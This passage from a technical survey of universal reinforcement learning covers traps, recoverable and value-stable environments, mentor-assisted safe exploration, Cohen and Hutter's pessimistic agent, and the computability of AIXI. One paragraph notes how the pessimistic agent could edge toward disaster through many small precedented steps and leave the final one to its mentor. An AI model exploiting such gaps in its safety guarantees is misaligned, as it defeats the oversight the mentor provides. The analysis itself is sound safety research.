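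If the horizon grows, every finite POMDP in which the agent can always get from one state to another is recoverable, so the condition is mild in that case. With discount weights of $1/t^2$, the agent would lose even less value while recovering from a mistake, but the horizon would grow in proportion to $t$, and the regret theorem would no longer hold.

### Value-stable environments

Ryabko and Hutter had earlier stated a similar condition without discounting. They imagine a person A, who learns how the environment works only after taking $k$ actions, perhaps all bad, and a person B, who has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can catch up with B except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$.

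More exactly, let $D_n$ be the amount by which A's total reward over the next $n$ steps falls short of B's typical reward. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every history of $k$ steps, A must have a policy for which

$$P\big(D_n > d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon\big) \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where $d(k,\varepsilon)/k$ goes to zero and the sum of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ is finite. The bound $\varphi$ may not depend on the history, so no past can make A's luck unusually slow to even out.

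For every countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter constructed a policy whose long-run average reward is the best possible with probability 1. The policy acts as if one candidate environment were the true one, and keeps testing others that would allow a higher reward. Value stability ensures that the policy can recover from these tests and that the reward it loses to them becomes negligible on average.

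The corridor isn't recoverable under geometric discounting, but it is value-stable, because A never loses more than 50 units of reward. Value stability also allows the loss from mistakes to grow. Ryabko and Hutter describe an endless row of slot machines, where the agent can move one machine up or return to the first. The best machines may be arbitrarily far along, but an optimal policy can move up so slowly that it has passed at most $\sqrt{k}$ machines after $k$ steps. An agent that has wasted a million steps can therefore catch up in about 1,000 moves.

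They also showed that it is not enough for every mistake to be reversible eventually. In their counterexample, action a always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, action b never gives a reward. In the others, b gives a reward of 2, but only after the agent has taken a at least $s$ times and has then taken b more times in a row than it has ever taken a. The more often the agent has taken a, the longer it takes to test b. After taking a one million times, for example, it needs one million unrewarded steps of b. Because $s$ differs between environments, an agent can succeed in all of them only by repeating the test forever. If b never gives a reward, each test brings the agent's average reward down to about 0.5 or less, when it could have been 1. Leike's ban on horizons that grow in proportion to $t$ likewise prevents this problem by keeping exploration from taking up a fixed share of the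 agent's lifetime.

Ryabko and Hutter show that a suitable policy exists by constructing one for the purpose, while Leike's theorem covers any agent already known to be asymptotically optimal in mean. Neither theorem helps when an agent can make a mistake it can't undo, such as a robot driving off a bridge.

### Asking a mentor

In the heaven-or-hell example, an agent could avoid the problem by asking someone who knows which door to take. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can ask for help in MDPs that have traps, infinitely many states and no resets. At each step, the agent sees the current state and may ask a mentor, who shows what they would do there. The agent never sees rewards.

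Regret here means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each acts for $T$ steps from the same start. An agent that goes to hell while the mentor goes to heaven has a regret of about $T$. If the mentor would also have gone to hell, the regret is zero, so low regret guarantees good performance only if the mentor performs well. The aim is to make both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than $T$, so that the agent performs about as well as the mentor and eventually rarely needs to ask.

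With infinitely many states, the agent may never see the same one twice, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to similar states. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by $n$ numbers and assume what they call local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, then

$$\big\| P(\cdot \mid s, \pi^m(s)) - P(\cdot \mid s, \pi^m(s')) \big\| \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

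The left side is the most that the probability of any set of next states can change when the agent, in state $s$, uses the mentor's action from $s'$ instead of the right action for $s$. It must be small if the two states are close. For example, a spot of 3 mm on an X-ray and one of 3.1 mm usually call for the same treatment. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the numbers that describe the state have to reflect this, or the assumption fails. Without local generalization, the agent cannot tell when a state is unfamiliar, and Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that avoiding catastrophe is then impossible even with a fairly simple mentor.

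The algorithm works as follows:

1. A standard learning method predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. The agent looks for a similar state, at most a distance $\varepsilon$ away, in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the predicted action.
3. If there is no such state, the agent asks, does what the mentor shows, and remembers the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

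For example, suppose states are points between 0 and 1, so $n = 1$, and let $L = 1$ and $T = 10^8$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem sets $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)} = 10^{-4}$ and the number of random questions at about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} = 10^6$. The agent asks only about 10,000 more questions in unfamiliar states, since that many intervals of length $\varepsilon$ cover the whole range. With one question per hundred steps, the agent makes about 100 wrong predictions in all. In a familiar state, each wrong prediction changes the probabilities of what comes next by at most $10^{-4}$, so the total chance that an error leads the agent somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone is about 0.01. The agent may then lose one unit of reward on every remaining step, so the regret is at most about $0.01 \times 10^8 = 10^6$.

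In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. The theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. For some of these classes, the next state must also be random enough not to concentrate on a few unlikely points.

The exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. An average regret of 0.01 takes about $10^8$ steps in one dimension, $10^{12}$ in two, and $10^{44}$ in ten. Plaut and colleagues say that their bounds are barely sublinear for large $n$, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They note that earlier work on infinite MDPs without traps, under a similar smoothness assumption, obtained the same exponent. The slow rate therefore seems to come from the infinite state space rather than from the traps. They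 suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is fully observable and that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly. In practice, recognising unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

### Other assumptions about the mentor

Kosoy (2019) and Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) had already proved regret bounds for agents with outside help, both for finitely many states. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues let the learner request additional information and asked how much of it is necessary. According to Plaut and colleagues, their bound grows in proportion to the number of states and includes a quantity that depends on the particular MDP. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown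 Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dropped states altogether but gave up regret bounds to do so.

| | Mentor | States | Prior | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | any policy from a known, fairly simple class | infinitely many, visible, with known distances | none | the mentor, from the start |
| Kosoy | never enters a trap, and sometimes acts optimally | finitely many, visible | equal weight on finitely many hypotheses | the best policy, from the start |
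| Cohen and Hutter | any policy from a countable class | none; percepts may depend on the whole history | positive weight on the true environment and the mentor's true policy | the mentor, from the agent's own history |

Kosoy makes the strongest assumption about the advisor and gets the strongest result. At any step, the agent can let the advisor act for it. The advisor never takes an action that lowers the long-run optimal value, and in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$. Each of the agent's $N$ hypotheses describes both an environment and an advisor.

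The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, as in Thompson sampling. But it takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The advisor never enters traps, so the actions the agent takes itself are safe. The agent can learn which actions are safe because the advisor takes good ones often enough for the agent to observe them.

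This lets the agent do better than its advisor. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who chooses at random is good enough. Always delegating to such an advisor would lead to large regret, but the agent's normalised regret shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the agent looks about 10,000 times further ahead, while the regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises only tenfold. However, the regret bound also contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, and this factor is already 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. One also has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

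In general environments, an agent has no recurring states in which to observe an advisor. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee for this case, along with their theorem on traps. Much like Inq, Mentee explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain, but it lets a mentor choose the exploratory actions. If the horizon is bounded, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero.

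In the experiment, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 cells. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of $-30$ at every step from then on. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor, and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor for help on about 7 per cent of steps. Its guarantee covers only its exploration, so it can still walk into a trap if it wrongly expects a high reward there.

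### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent is also cautious when it acts on its own. It selects candidate environments by their current weight, starting with the heaviest, until their combined weight reaches a fraction $\beta$ of the total, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across these environments is highest.

Such an agent would hardly ever explore on its own, so it has a mentor. At each step it draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve there. It asks the mentor for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

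The main result is that, if $\beta$ is high enough, the agent avoids causing events that have never happened before. For each such event $E$, the agent's class contains a twin of the true environment $\mu$, which behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. No observation before $E$ can distinguish the two, so the twin's weight remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. With a high enough $\beta$, the agent therefore always takes the twin into account. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The dogmatic priors that can keep AIXI on a foolish policy forever also rely on twins with imaginary punishments.

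The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Nobody has to define the bad events in advance, because the bound applies to every event that a program can check within certain limits on time and memory. But the bound can require extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.001, $\beta$ must be at least 0.999999 to keep the probability below 1 per cent. In a large class of environments, $w(\mu)$ may be far smaller than 0.1. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at the start, until the agent's belief in the true environment has grown.

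The agent does more than imitate the mentor, however high $\beta$ is. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer will therefore eventually become 99 per cent certain that someone is favouring heads, which would probably never happen if the mentor made all the choices. The safety theorem allows this because it limits only the agent's own first-time actions, and the choice that finally convinces the observer may be the mentor's. In the same way, the agent could bring a situation close to disaster through many small steps, each with a precedent, and leave the last one to the mentor.

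## Computable environments and the other conditions AIXI keeps

Most of the guarantees so far for agents that use a mixture, such as on-policy value convergence and the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, require the true environment to have positive prior weight. AIXI meets this condition in every computable environment because its class contains them all. Hutter writes that the theory assumes nothing else about the environment. But the theory does put conditions on the actions, percepts, rewards and discount function.

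### Two classes of environments

An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any sequence of percepts, given the actions, to any desired precision. Hutter assumes that the true environment is computable, but AIXI's mixture covers the larger class of lower semicomputable environments. For these, a program need only produce increasingly accurate lower bounds on the probability.

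The larger class includes programs that may at some point produce no further output. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and, on heads, outputs 0 forever. On tails it tosses again, then outputs 1 forever if the second toss is heads, or calculates endlessly without output if it is tails. The first percept is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, which add up to only 3/4. One can estimate such probabilities by running a program on every possible series of tosses and adding up the probabilities of the runs that have produced the percept so far. The estimates never decrease as the runs continue. But in general nobody can know whether a run that has produced nothing yet would produce something later, so nobody knows how close the estimates are to the true probabilities.

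Functions that may lose probability in this way are called semimeasures. The probability of a series of percepts must be at least as large as the combined probability of all its continuations:

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \sum_{e} \nu(e_{1:t}\, e \,\|\, a_{1:t+1}).$$

An ordinary probability measure satisfies this condition with equality and gives the empty history probability 1. The difference between the two sides is the semimeasure loss. Every environment found only in the larger class has some loss, because if the probabilities of finitely many percepts add up to 1, lower estimates for all but one of them give an upper estimate for the last, which makes the environment computable.

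Hutter needs the larger class because a program can list it. Each lower semicomputable semimeasure corresponds to a machine that takes coin tosses as input, as Leike explains, so a list of all such machines is a list of all the candidates. No program can list exactly the computable measures. A short argument for sequences of bits shows why:

1. Suppose a program did list them. Then one could compute their mixture, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, to any precision.
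2. One could then compute a sequence that always continues with the bit the mixture considers less likely. Allowing for rounding, the mixture gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 0.6.
3. This sequence is computable, so the measure that outputs it with certainty is on the list, with some weight $w$. By dominance, the mixture gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at least $w$. But by step 2 it gives them at most $0.6^t$, which eventually falls below $w$.

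In the larger class, the argument fails at step 2 because the mixture is only lower semicomputable, so no program can reliably determine which bit is less likely under it.

The larger class also contains its own mixture, since adding up the current lower estimates for all the candidates gives a lower estimate for $\xi$. Leike uses this to bring Thompson sampling close to AIXI. Suppose $\xi$ itself gets a weight of 0.99 as a candidate, and the other candidates share the remaining 0.01 in their old proportions. The new mixture is $0.99\,\xi + 0.01\,\xi = \xi$, so no observation can shift weight between $\xi$ and the rest. The agent therefore follows AIXI's policy after 99 draws in 100 on average. It earns nearly the highest possible average reward under the prior and is still asymptotically optimal in mean.

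The missing probability can distort an agent's choices. In an example from Leike, an agent seeks surprise instead of reward and considers two candidate environments equally likely. Action β produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments, and otherwise nothing. Action α produces a percept with probability only 0.1, but this percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. The agent's measure of expected surprise, $-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e)$, is 0.43 for α and 0.5 for β. The agent therefore chooses β, although it can learn nothing from that action.

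Rescaling the probabilities at each step to add up to 1 removes the loss. But according to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, let alone one that keeps the mixture lower semicomputable.

### What computability buys

The first benefit of considering only computable environments is that there are countably many of them, because each has a finite program. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many candidates, since at most 100 can have a weight of 0.01 or more, at most 1,000 can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and so on.

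The programs also supply the prior, since their lengths determine the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Every weight is positive, so each environment in the class has its own finite bound on prediction errors. For a deterministic environment $\mu$, consider a predictor that always guesses the percept that is most probable under the mixture. Whenever it is wrong, the mixture gave the true percept a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the whole history falls by at least half. By dominance, this probability never falls below about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 1,000 bits, the predictor makes at most about 1,000 mistakes however long it runs, up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

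Some restriction on the environment is unavoidable, because for any predictor there is a sequence in which every bit is the one the predictor gave the lower probability. Such a sequence also exists for AIXI's mixture, but no program can compute it.

Leike's positive results need only a countable class of environments that contains the true one. On-policy value convergence, the asymptotic optimality of Thompson sampling and its sublinear regret in recoverable environments would still hold if the class also included an uncomputable environment with a weight of, for example, 0.001.

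The negative results do use computability, to ensure that the class contains the environments their proofs need. Orseau proves that AIXI stops exploring by constructing an environment in which it fails, and Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal by constructing one that favours a given policy. Both environments belong to the class because they are computable. Orseau's contains a period without reward whose length depends on the discount weights, so the discount function must be computable too.

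### Is the world computable?

Leike defends the assumption with physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and there is no evidence that the universe is uncomputable. Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a physical system with finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, at most about $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ bits for one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that such a system can go through only finitely many changes of state per second.

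Taken at face value, the second part of the argument also supports the finite-state assumption, because a system that holds finitely many bits has finitely many distinguishable states. But there could be $2^{10^{43}}$ of them, too many for an algorithm that has to visit them all. Having finitely many states also doesn't guarantee that an environment is computable, because the probabilities of moving between them could be uncomputable. Leike writes that the class of computable environments includes all finite-state POMDPs, but strictly speaking this holds only if their probabilities are computable.

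Beyond computability, Hutter assumes that a noisy world still follows fairly simple rules, with a description far shorter than the record of what the agent has seen. The bounds are useful only under this stronger assumption. A computable environment whose shortest program has $10^{30}$ bits has a finite bound on prediction errors, but no agent would live long enough to benefit from it.

### What the mixture learns in an uncomputable environment

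Leike tests the assumption with a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number $r$. No program can produce the digits of $r$, so the coin is not in AIXI's class. The mixture does contain a coin for every rational number $q$, and some of these are very close to $r$. By dominance, the expected divergence between truth and mixture over $T$ tosses is at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{w(q)} + T \times (\text{divergence per toss between } r \text{ and } q).$$

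If $r$ is close to 1/2, the divergence per toss is about $2(q-r)^2$. When $q$ is $r$ rounded to 10 binary digits, the error is at most 1/2048, and the digits take 10 bits to describe. For a million tosses, the bound is about $10 \ln 2 + 0.5 \approx 7.4$, apart from a small overhead for the rest of the program. With 20 digits and a trillion tosses, it is about 14.3. Unlike the total for a computable coin, this total keeps growing forever, but so slowly that the average error per toss goes to zero.

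The mixture never learns everything about this coin. With probability 1, the long-run share of heads is exactly $r$, but the mixture gives this event probability 0, even after any finite number of flips. No other predictor could avoid this problem for all coins. The events "the share of heads is exactly $r$" exclude each other for different values of $r$, so a predictor can give positive probability to only countably many of them.

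This hardly affects an agent with a bounded horizon, because the exact long-run share of heads makes no difference to its rewards over the next few hundred steps. By one of Leike's theorems, the error in the agent's estimate of its own policy's value still averages out to zero over time.

The mixture can also do well on questions that no program can answer. Suppose an environment goes through a list of all computer programs. At step $n$ the agent guesses whether the $n$th program ever stops, and the environment then reveals the answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can give all the answers, so the environment is uncomputable. But someone who knew that exactly $k$ of the first million programs stop could run all million in parallel until $k$ had stopped, and conclude that the others never will. The numbers $k$ and one million take about 20 bits each. The mixture therefore contains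 a program of roughly 40 bits, plus a fixed part and some overhead, that gives the first million answers correctly. By the halving argument, a predictor that uses the mixture makes at most about as many mistakes on those million questions as this program has bits.

The assumption does matter if the uncomputable part has no short description. Suppose an infinite list of fair coin tosses is fixed in advance, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each result it guesses correctly. An agent that knew the list would earn 1 at every step. AIXI's mixture can't predict the results better than chance, so a predictor that relies on it earns 0.5 per step on average.

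### Realizability

An environment is realizable for an agent if the agent's prior gives it positive weight. Realizability therefore depends on the agent's class of environments as well as the environment itself, whereas computability depends only on the environment. The secret list of coin tosses becomes realizable if one adds that list to the class, though it remains uncomputable. An environment that gives a reward at every prime-numbered step is computable, but it is unrealizable for an agent whose class contains only finite MDPs. AIXI's class includes every computable environment, so all of them are realizable for AIXI, but the smaller classes that a real computer can handle leave some out.

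*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI needs realizability for its actions more than for its predictions. By dominance, the mixture predicts almost as well as any candidate in its class, whether or not the class contains the truth. For a candidate $\nu$ and any history at all,

$$-\ln \xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\le\; -\ln \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) + \ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total logarithmic prediction loss, which exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most a constant. No similar bound limits the reward an agent loses by acting on these predictions.

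Suppose, for example, that an agent tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. At each step the agent can bet on heads or tails, for a reward of 1 if it is right, or take a safe reward of 0.55. It sees the result either way. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around $1.5^{100} \approx 4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. The lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, and the agent's belief switches with it.

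Whenever heads or tails leads by three or more tosses, the agent expects to win more than 0.55 by betting, so it bets, but it gets only 0.5 on average. On nearly every step it therefore gets 0.05 less than it would by not betting, and it never corrects this mistake. When it is sure of a bias, it expects 0.6, so its estimate of its own policy's value also stays wrong. On-policy value convergence holds for every policy in every realizable environment, but it fails here even though the coin is computable and the agent observes every toss.

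### A world larger than the agent

An agent with limited memory may be unable to include the true environment in the class of environments it considers. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) concludes that such an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should instead keep adapting to recent experience, which researchers call tracking.

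Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 at each step and the other gives nothing. A random list of a million entries determines which lever is good for each period of 1,000 steps, and the list repeats when it ends. An agent with enough memory can learn the whole list and eventually get every reward. An agent with one bit of memory can't, but it can remember which lever last gave a reward and switch when that lever stops giving them. The good lever changes at the start of about half the periods, so this agent misses about one reward every 2,000 steps. An agent that settles on one lever misses about half the rewards.

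AIXI avoids the problem because it has unlimited computing power. *Embedded Agency* objects that AIXI therefore defines intelligence only for an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and has fewer possible states, so it cannot have a different internal state for every state of the world.

This counting argument applies to the world's state, but a huge world may still have short laws. An agent might then be able to store the laws but not calculate what they predict, so the true environment would formally be in the agent's class, but the agent couldn't use it. If a large world has no short laws, the agent can't even store the right candidate.

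How much of the world is compressible is an open question. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), that large neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. One argument for this is that deep networks tend to learn simple functions that explain their data, and that fewer such solutions are available to larger networks. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, a large enough network with suitable training might find the function that generates the data, whereas under the big world hypothesis an agent has to keep deciding what to remember and what to forget.

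### Hypotheses that leave something open

Another response is to let hypotheses describe only part of the world. In the theory of imprecise probability, a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The hypothesis asserts that the truth lies in the set and makes no claim about where. A common decision rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p^{\pi'}[\text{total reward}],$$

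where $C$ is the credal set.

This solves the problem with the fair coin. Suppose the agent replaces its two exact candidates with a single hypothesis, that the probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on either side then has a worst case of 0.4, so the agent takes the safe 0.55, which is the right choice. This choice would also be safe if the probability changed from toss to toss within this range, even in response to the agent's bets. An ordinary Bayesian agent would need a candidate that described these changes exactly.

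Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this approach, which they call infra-Bayesianism. Their 2025 paper *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* covers agents that must learn which of several such hypotheses holds. Each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every decision, and the environment may follow any distribution in that set, even one chosen to harm the agent. Realizability then requires only that one of the sets contain the truth. For example, an agent could count heads to tell a coin whose probability of heads stays between 0.4 and 0.6 from one whose probability stays between 0.7 and 0.9, without finding a rule for individual tosses.

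The guarantee is weaker in return, because it compares the agent's reward with what it could have been sure of getting if it had known the right set, rather than with what the best policy would get in the actual environment. If the coin in the example always has a 0.6 probability of heads, the cautious agent gets 0.55 per step when it could have had 0.6. If a hypothesis rules nothing out, every action has the same worst case, so the agent can't use the hypothesis to choose between them.

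Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also maximises a worst case, but over ordinary candidate environments, each of which assigns an exact probability to every percept. Its guarantees still require the true environment to be one of these candidates.

### Actions, percepts, rewards and discounting

The other conditions that AIXI keeps mostly ensure that expected values are finite and that an optimal policy exists. Leike assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite sum. Together, these assumptions guarantee a deterministic optimal policy in every environment. Hutter makes nearly the same assumptions in his 2003 introduction, but uses a finite lifespan instead of discounting.

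| Condition | Purpose | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | There is always a best action. | If action $n$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/n$, every action is worse than the next. |
| Finitely many percepts | There are only finitely many deterministic plans for any given number of steps. | A percept that is a real number could carry infinitely many digits of information. |
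| Bounded rewards | Expected rewards are finite. | If the reward is $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, each case adds 1 to the expected value, which is infinite. |
| Discount weights with a finite sum | Total reward is finite, and the distant future matters little. | If the agent can collect a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ at a step $t$ of its choice, waiting one more step is always better. |

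The first two conditions are less restrictive than they look. Hutter imagines an agent with a camera that exchanges about 65,000 bits with its environment at each step and lives for about four billion steps. There are $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent can try or see only a tiny fraction of them. Leike considers finite sets natural because a real agent sends and receives a finite amount of information at each step. He suggests that the conditions could be relaxed, for example to allow compact sets such as the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included. One might then have to settle for policies within a small $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

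One can rescale any bounded range of rewards to lie between 0 and 1 by multiplying the rewards by a positive number and adding a constant. The multiplication never changes which policy is best. Adding the constant does not either if the environment is an ordinary probability measure, but it can if the environment has semimeasure loss.

### Utilities in place of rewards, and histories that end

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, replaces rewards with a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each complete history. The discounted sum of rewards is one example. Other utility functions, such as those that depend only on what the agent observes, need no reward signal.

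Instead of bounded rewards and discounting, the paper requires a continuous utility function, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Suppose an agent wants a warning light to stay off. A utility of 1 if the light never comes on and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because after any number of dark steps the utility can still be 0 or 1. If each dark step $t$ instead adds $2^{-t}$, the utility is continuous, since all the steps after step 10 together add less than 0.001. An optimal policy always exists for a continuous utility function.

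Some of AIXI's candidates may stop producing percepts, so the agent also needs to know what a history that breaks off is worth. Researchers have often treated the semimeasure loss as a chance of death. The paper gives an example with two actions and discount weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Without normalisation, always taking action 1 is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t} = 1$. Always taking action 2 is worth

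$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2 \times 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3},$$

because the interaction survives the first $t$ steps with probability $2^{-t}$. The first policy is better.

If we subtract 2 from every reward, action 1 gives $-1$ and action 2 gives 0, so the values of the two policies are $-1$ and 0. The agent now prefers action 2, which may kill it, because it no longer loses any reward by dying, while action 1 gives it $-1$ at every step. The same shift would make no difference in an ordinary environment. In 2016, Martin, Everitt and Hutter had described suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

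The paper finds no strong reason to think that the loss tends to match an actual chance of death. A candidate that falls silent may simply have failed to predict what comes next. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the semimeasure $\nu$ stands for a credal set. This set, called the core of $\nu$, contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. The missing probability can then go to any continuation of the history. The paper evaluates a policy by its worst case over the core,

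$$\min_{p \in \mathrm{Core}(\nu^\pi)} \mathbb{E}_p[u],$$

which equals a generalised expected value known as the Choquet integral.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives 0 forever. This is worth as much as death, so both interpretations give AIXI's usual value function. In the example with two actions, however, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 forever. Always taking action 2 then earns 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 at each step for which the interaction continues, for a total of $1 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac43$. Always taking action 1 is still worth 1. An agent therefore chooses action 1 if it treats the missing probability as death, and action 2 if it treats it as ignorance.

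The paper doesn't settle which interpretation is right. It notes that ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst, so the credal-set view needs a separate argument for the pessimistic rule. For some utilities of finite histories, the death interpretation gives values that no Choquet integral can reproduce, for instance when rewards can be negative and ending early is better than the worst continuation.

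## Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what approximations achieve

AIXI's class of environments contains every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI's own actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for every choice of universal Turing machine.

1. Then there would be a computable environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. After the agent's first deviation, it gives a reward of 1 forever.
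2. This environment belongs to AIXI's class, with some weight $w$. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it earns nothing there. Its estimate of its own value converges to the truth, so at some point it expects less than $w$.
3. But the environment predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below $w$, and deviating is worth at least $w \times 1$ in the mixture. AIXI maximises value in the mixture and therefore can't expect less than $w$, which contradicts step 2.

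An ordinary program can approximate some uncomputable quantities, but not all. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be approximable in this way, because otherwise it can't guide practical research.

### Three levels of computability

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by how far they are from being computable. For AIXI, three levels matter most.

A problem is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. If the answer is a real number, such as a value, the program must calculate it to any desired precision.

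A problem is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody knows when it has settled. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No program can answer this correctly in every case, but a program can run the given one, guess "no" while it is running, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right. Leike and Hutter compare limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever someone interrupts it.

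Beyond this level, even guessing fails. One example is the question of whether a program stops on every input. Suppose a guesser settled on the right answer for every program. We could then write a program $q$ that contains a copy of its own text and runs the guesser on it. On input $n$, $q$ checks the guesses from the $n$th onward and stops as soon as it finds a "no". If the guesses settle on "yes", there are no more "no" guesses after some point, so $q$ runs forever on large inputs and the right answer is "no". If they settle on "no", $q$ always finds one and stops on every input, so the right answer is "yes".

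Logicians name the levels after the form of the question. "Is there a step at which the program stops?" has one quantifier, and questions of this form make up the class $\Sigma_1$. "For every input, is there a step at which the program stops?" has two and belongs to $\Pi_2$. The computable problems form the class $\Delta_1$ and the limit-computable ones $\Delta_2$, while $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ are higher levels. A hypothetical machine that could look up the answer to every halting question could compute everything in $\Delta_2$ and limit-compute everything in $\Delta_3$. A problem is $\Sigma_1$-hard if solving it would solve the halting problem, and $\Pi_2$-hard if solving it would determine which programs stop on every input.

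### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI in the hierarchy

Solomonoff's prior is AIXI's mixture without the actions. It gives a sequence the probability that a universal Turing machine fed random bits produces output starting with that sequence. A companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), determines the levels of several versions of the prior. The table combines these results with those for AIXI, as upper and lower bounds on how hard the problems are. The value of an ε-optimal policy is always within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value.

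| | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior: probability of a sequence | lower semicomputable | not computable |
| Solomonoff's prior: probability of what comes next | limit computable | neither lower nor upper semicomputable |
| The same, using only programs with endless output | $\Delta_3$ | not limit computable* |
| AIXI | $\Delta_3$ | not computable; $\Sigma_1$-hard* |
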